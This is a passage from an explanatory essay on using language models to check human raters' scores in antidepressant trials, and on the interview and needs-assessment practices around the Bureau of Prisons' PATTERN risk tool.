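Supplier updates would also be a problem for an agency that adopted a model, because replacing the model is like replacing every assessor on the same day. A small shift in strictness would affect everyone's predicted risk. The agency could guard against this by keeping a few hundred old cases, scoring them with each new version, and refitting the table that turns scores into probabilities if the scores had changed.

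### Using models to check the raters

Models can also check for errors while people still do the scoring. Companies that run antidepressant trials already pay for this kind of checking, because scoring errors can hide a drug's effect. A rater interviews each patient and scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6 on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), and expert reviewers listen to recordings and rescore them.

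Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the review in *The MADRS Pipeline*, using 1,602 real trial interviews of about 40 minutes each. Their software transcribes the recording, and GPT-4.1 picks out the passages relevant to each symptom. RoBERTa, a small, older language model that they trained on reviewers' scores from 1,100 interviews, then scores each symptom. Finally, the software compares its scores with the rater's to determine whether the rater's are acceptable.

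The software's totals differed from the reviewers' by an average of 3 points out of 60 on 251 interviews that were not used to train it, and about 90 per cent of its item scores were within one point of theirs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had instructions but no training on the reviewers' scores, ranked patients almost as well. Their totals had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the reviewers', compared with 0.87 for the trained software, but their average error was about 4 points. Training therefore mainly helped the software match the reviewers' strictness, which matters for any tool with a cut-off.

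Checking the raters was much harder. Reviewers had labelled 610 interviews, 60 of them unacceptable. The researchers repeatedly trained the checker on half of the interviews and tested it on the other half, which contained 30 unacceptable and 275 acceptable ones. The last column below is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

| Scores used to check the rater | Unacceptable interviews caught, of 30 | Acceptable interviews wrongly flagged, of 275 | Matthews coefficient |
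|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers' | 24 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Trained model's | 8 | 36 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1's | 8 | 52 | 0.05 |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the reviewers based their labels on the gap between their own scores and the rater's. The second row shows how the software would perform without the reviewers. It missed 22 of the 30 bad interviews, so a trial that relied on it alone would accept most of the bad scores.

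The software could still help reviewers decide which interviews to listen to first. It flagged about 44, of which 8 (about 19 per cent) were unacceptable, compared with 10 per cent of all the interviews. A reviewer who started with the flagged interviews would find problems about twice as fast as one who chose at random. Reviewers would also have to keep sampling unflagged interviews to find the mistakes that the software misses.

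The researchers also tried ignoring any disagreement no larger than the model's usual error on that symptom, to keep the software from flagging raters' scores because of its own mistakes. The results got steadily worse as they allowed for more error, probably because the raters' mistakes were often about the same size as the model's. The allowance therefore discarded real errors along with false alarms.

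The Bureau's PATTERN simulator was also an automated check on human scorers, and it found discrepancies in more than a fifth of cases. This check was easier because the items have definite values in a database. For items that need interpretation, the checker has to be considerably more accurate than the people it checks, and a model that accurate might be a better choice to score the items itself.

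### What an interview adds

The software in the depression study depended on a trained rater to conduct the interview, which meant asking scripted questions, choosing when to follow up, and getting patients to talk about suicidal thoughts. The software then scored only the words, without the patient's tone or facial expression, although one of the ten symptoms is apparent sadness. Farber's models likewise received cases that someone else had written up.

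The Bureau's separate needs assessment, which covers subjects that PATTERN leaves out, shows what happens when nobody asks the questions. Prisoners assess themselves on four of its 13 needs: anger, antisocial peers, thinking patterns, and family and parenting. GAO found that just under 70 per cent completed each of these within 30 days of arrival. Some refused, left questions blank or didn't know they had to do it, and for others the system timed out. Prisoners who do not complete them cannot earn credits. A 2024 Justice Department review also found that some of the initial needs assessments did not measure what they were meant to.

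Removing the interviewer therefore leaves the interpretation of these items to the person being assessed, who has the most at stake. If a man says that none of his friends break the law, an interviewer who has read his file can ask about the two co-defendants he grew up with. A language model could perhaps be used to ask such questions too, but someone would have to test whether prisoners answer it as fully as they answer a person.

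An interview also lets the person correct or explain his record, for example by saying that a conviction belongs to his brother or that he lost a job because the factory closed. But this helps little if the assessor ignores him or the formula is secret, as Rodríguez found with COMPAS. PATTERN is easier to check because the government publishes its items and points, so a prisoner who knows his own record can recalculate his score.

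A prisoner may find it harder to get the record changed. Bureau officials told GAO that when a prisoner transfers, codes for programmes at his old prison sometimes stay on his record by mistake, and that only staff at that prison, not his current case manager, can remove them.
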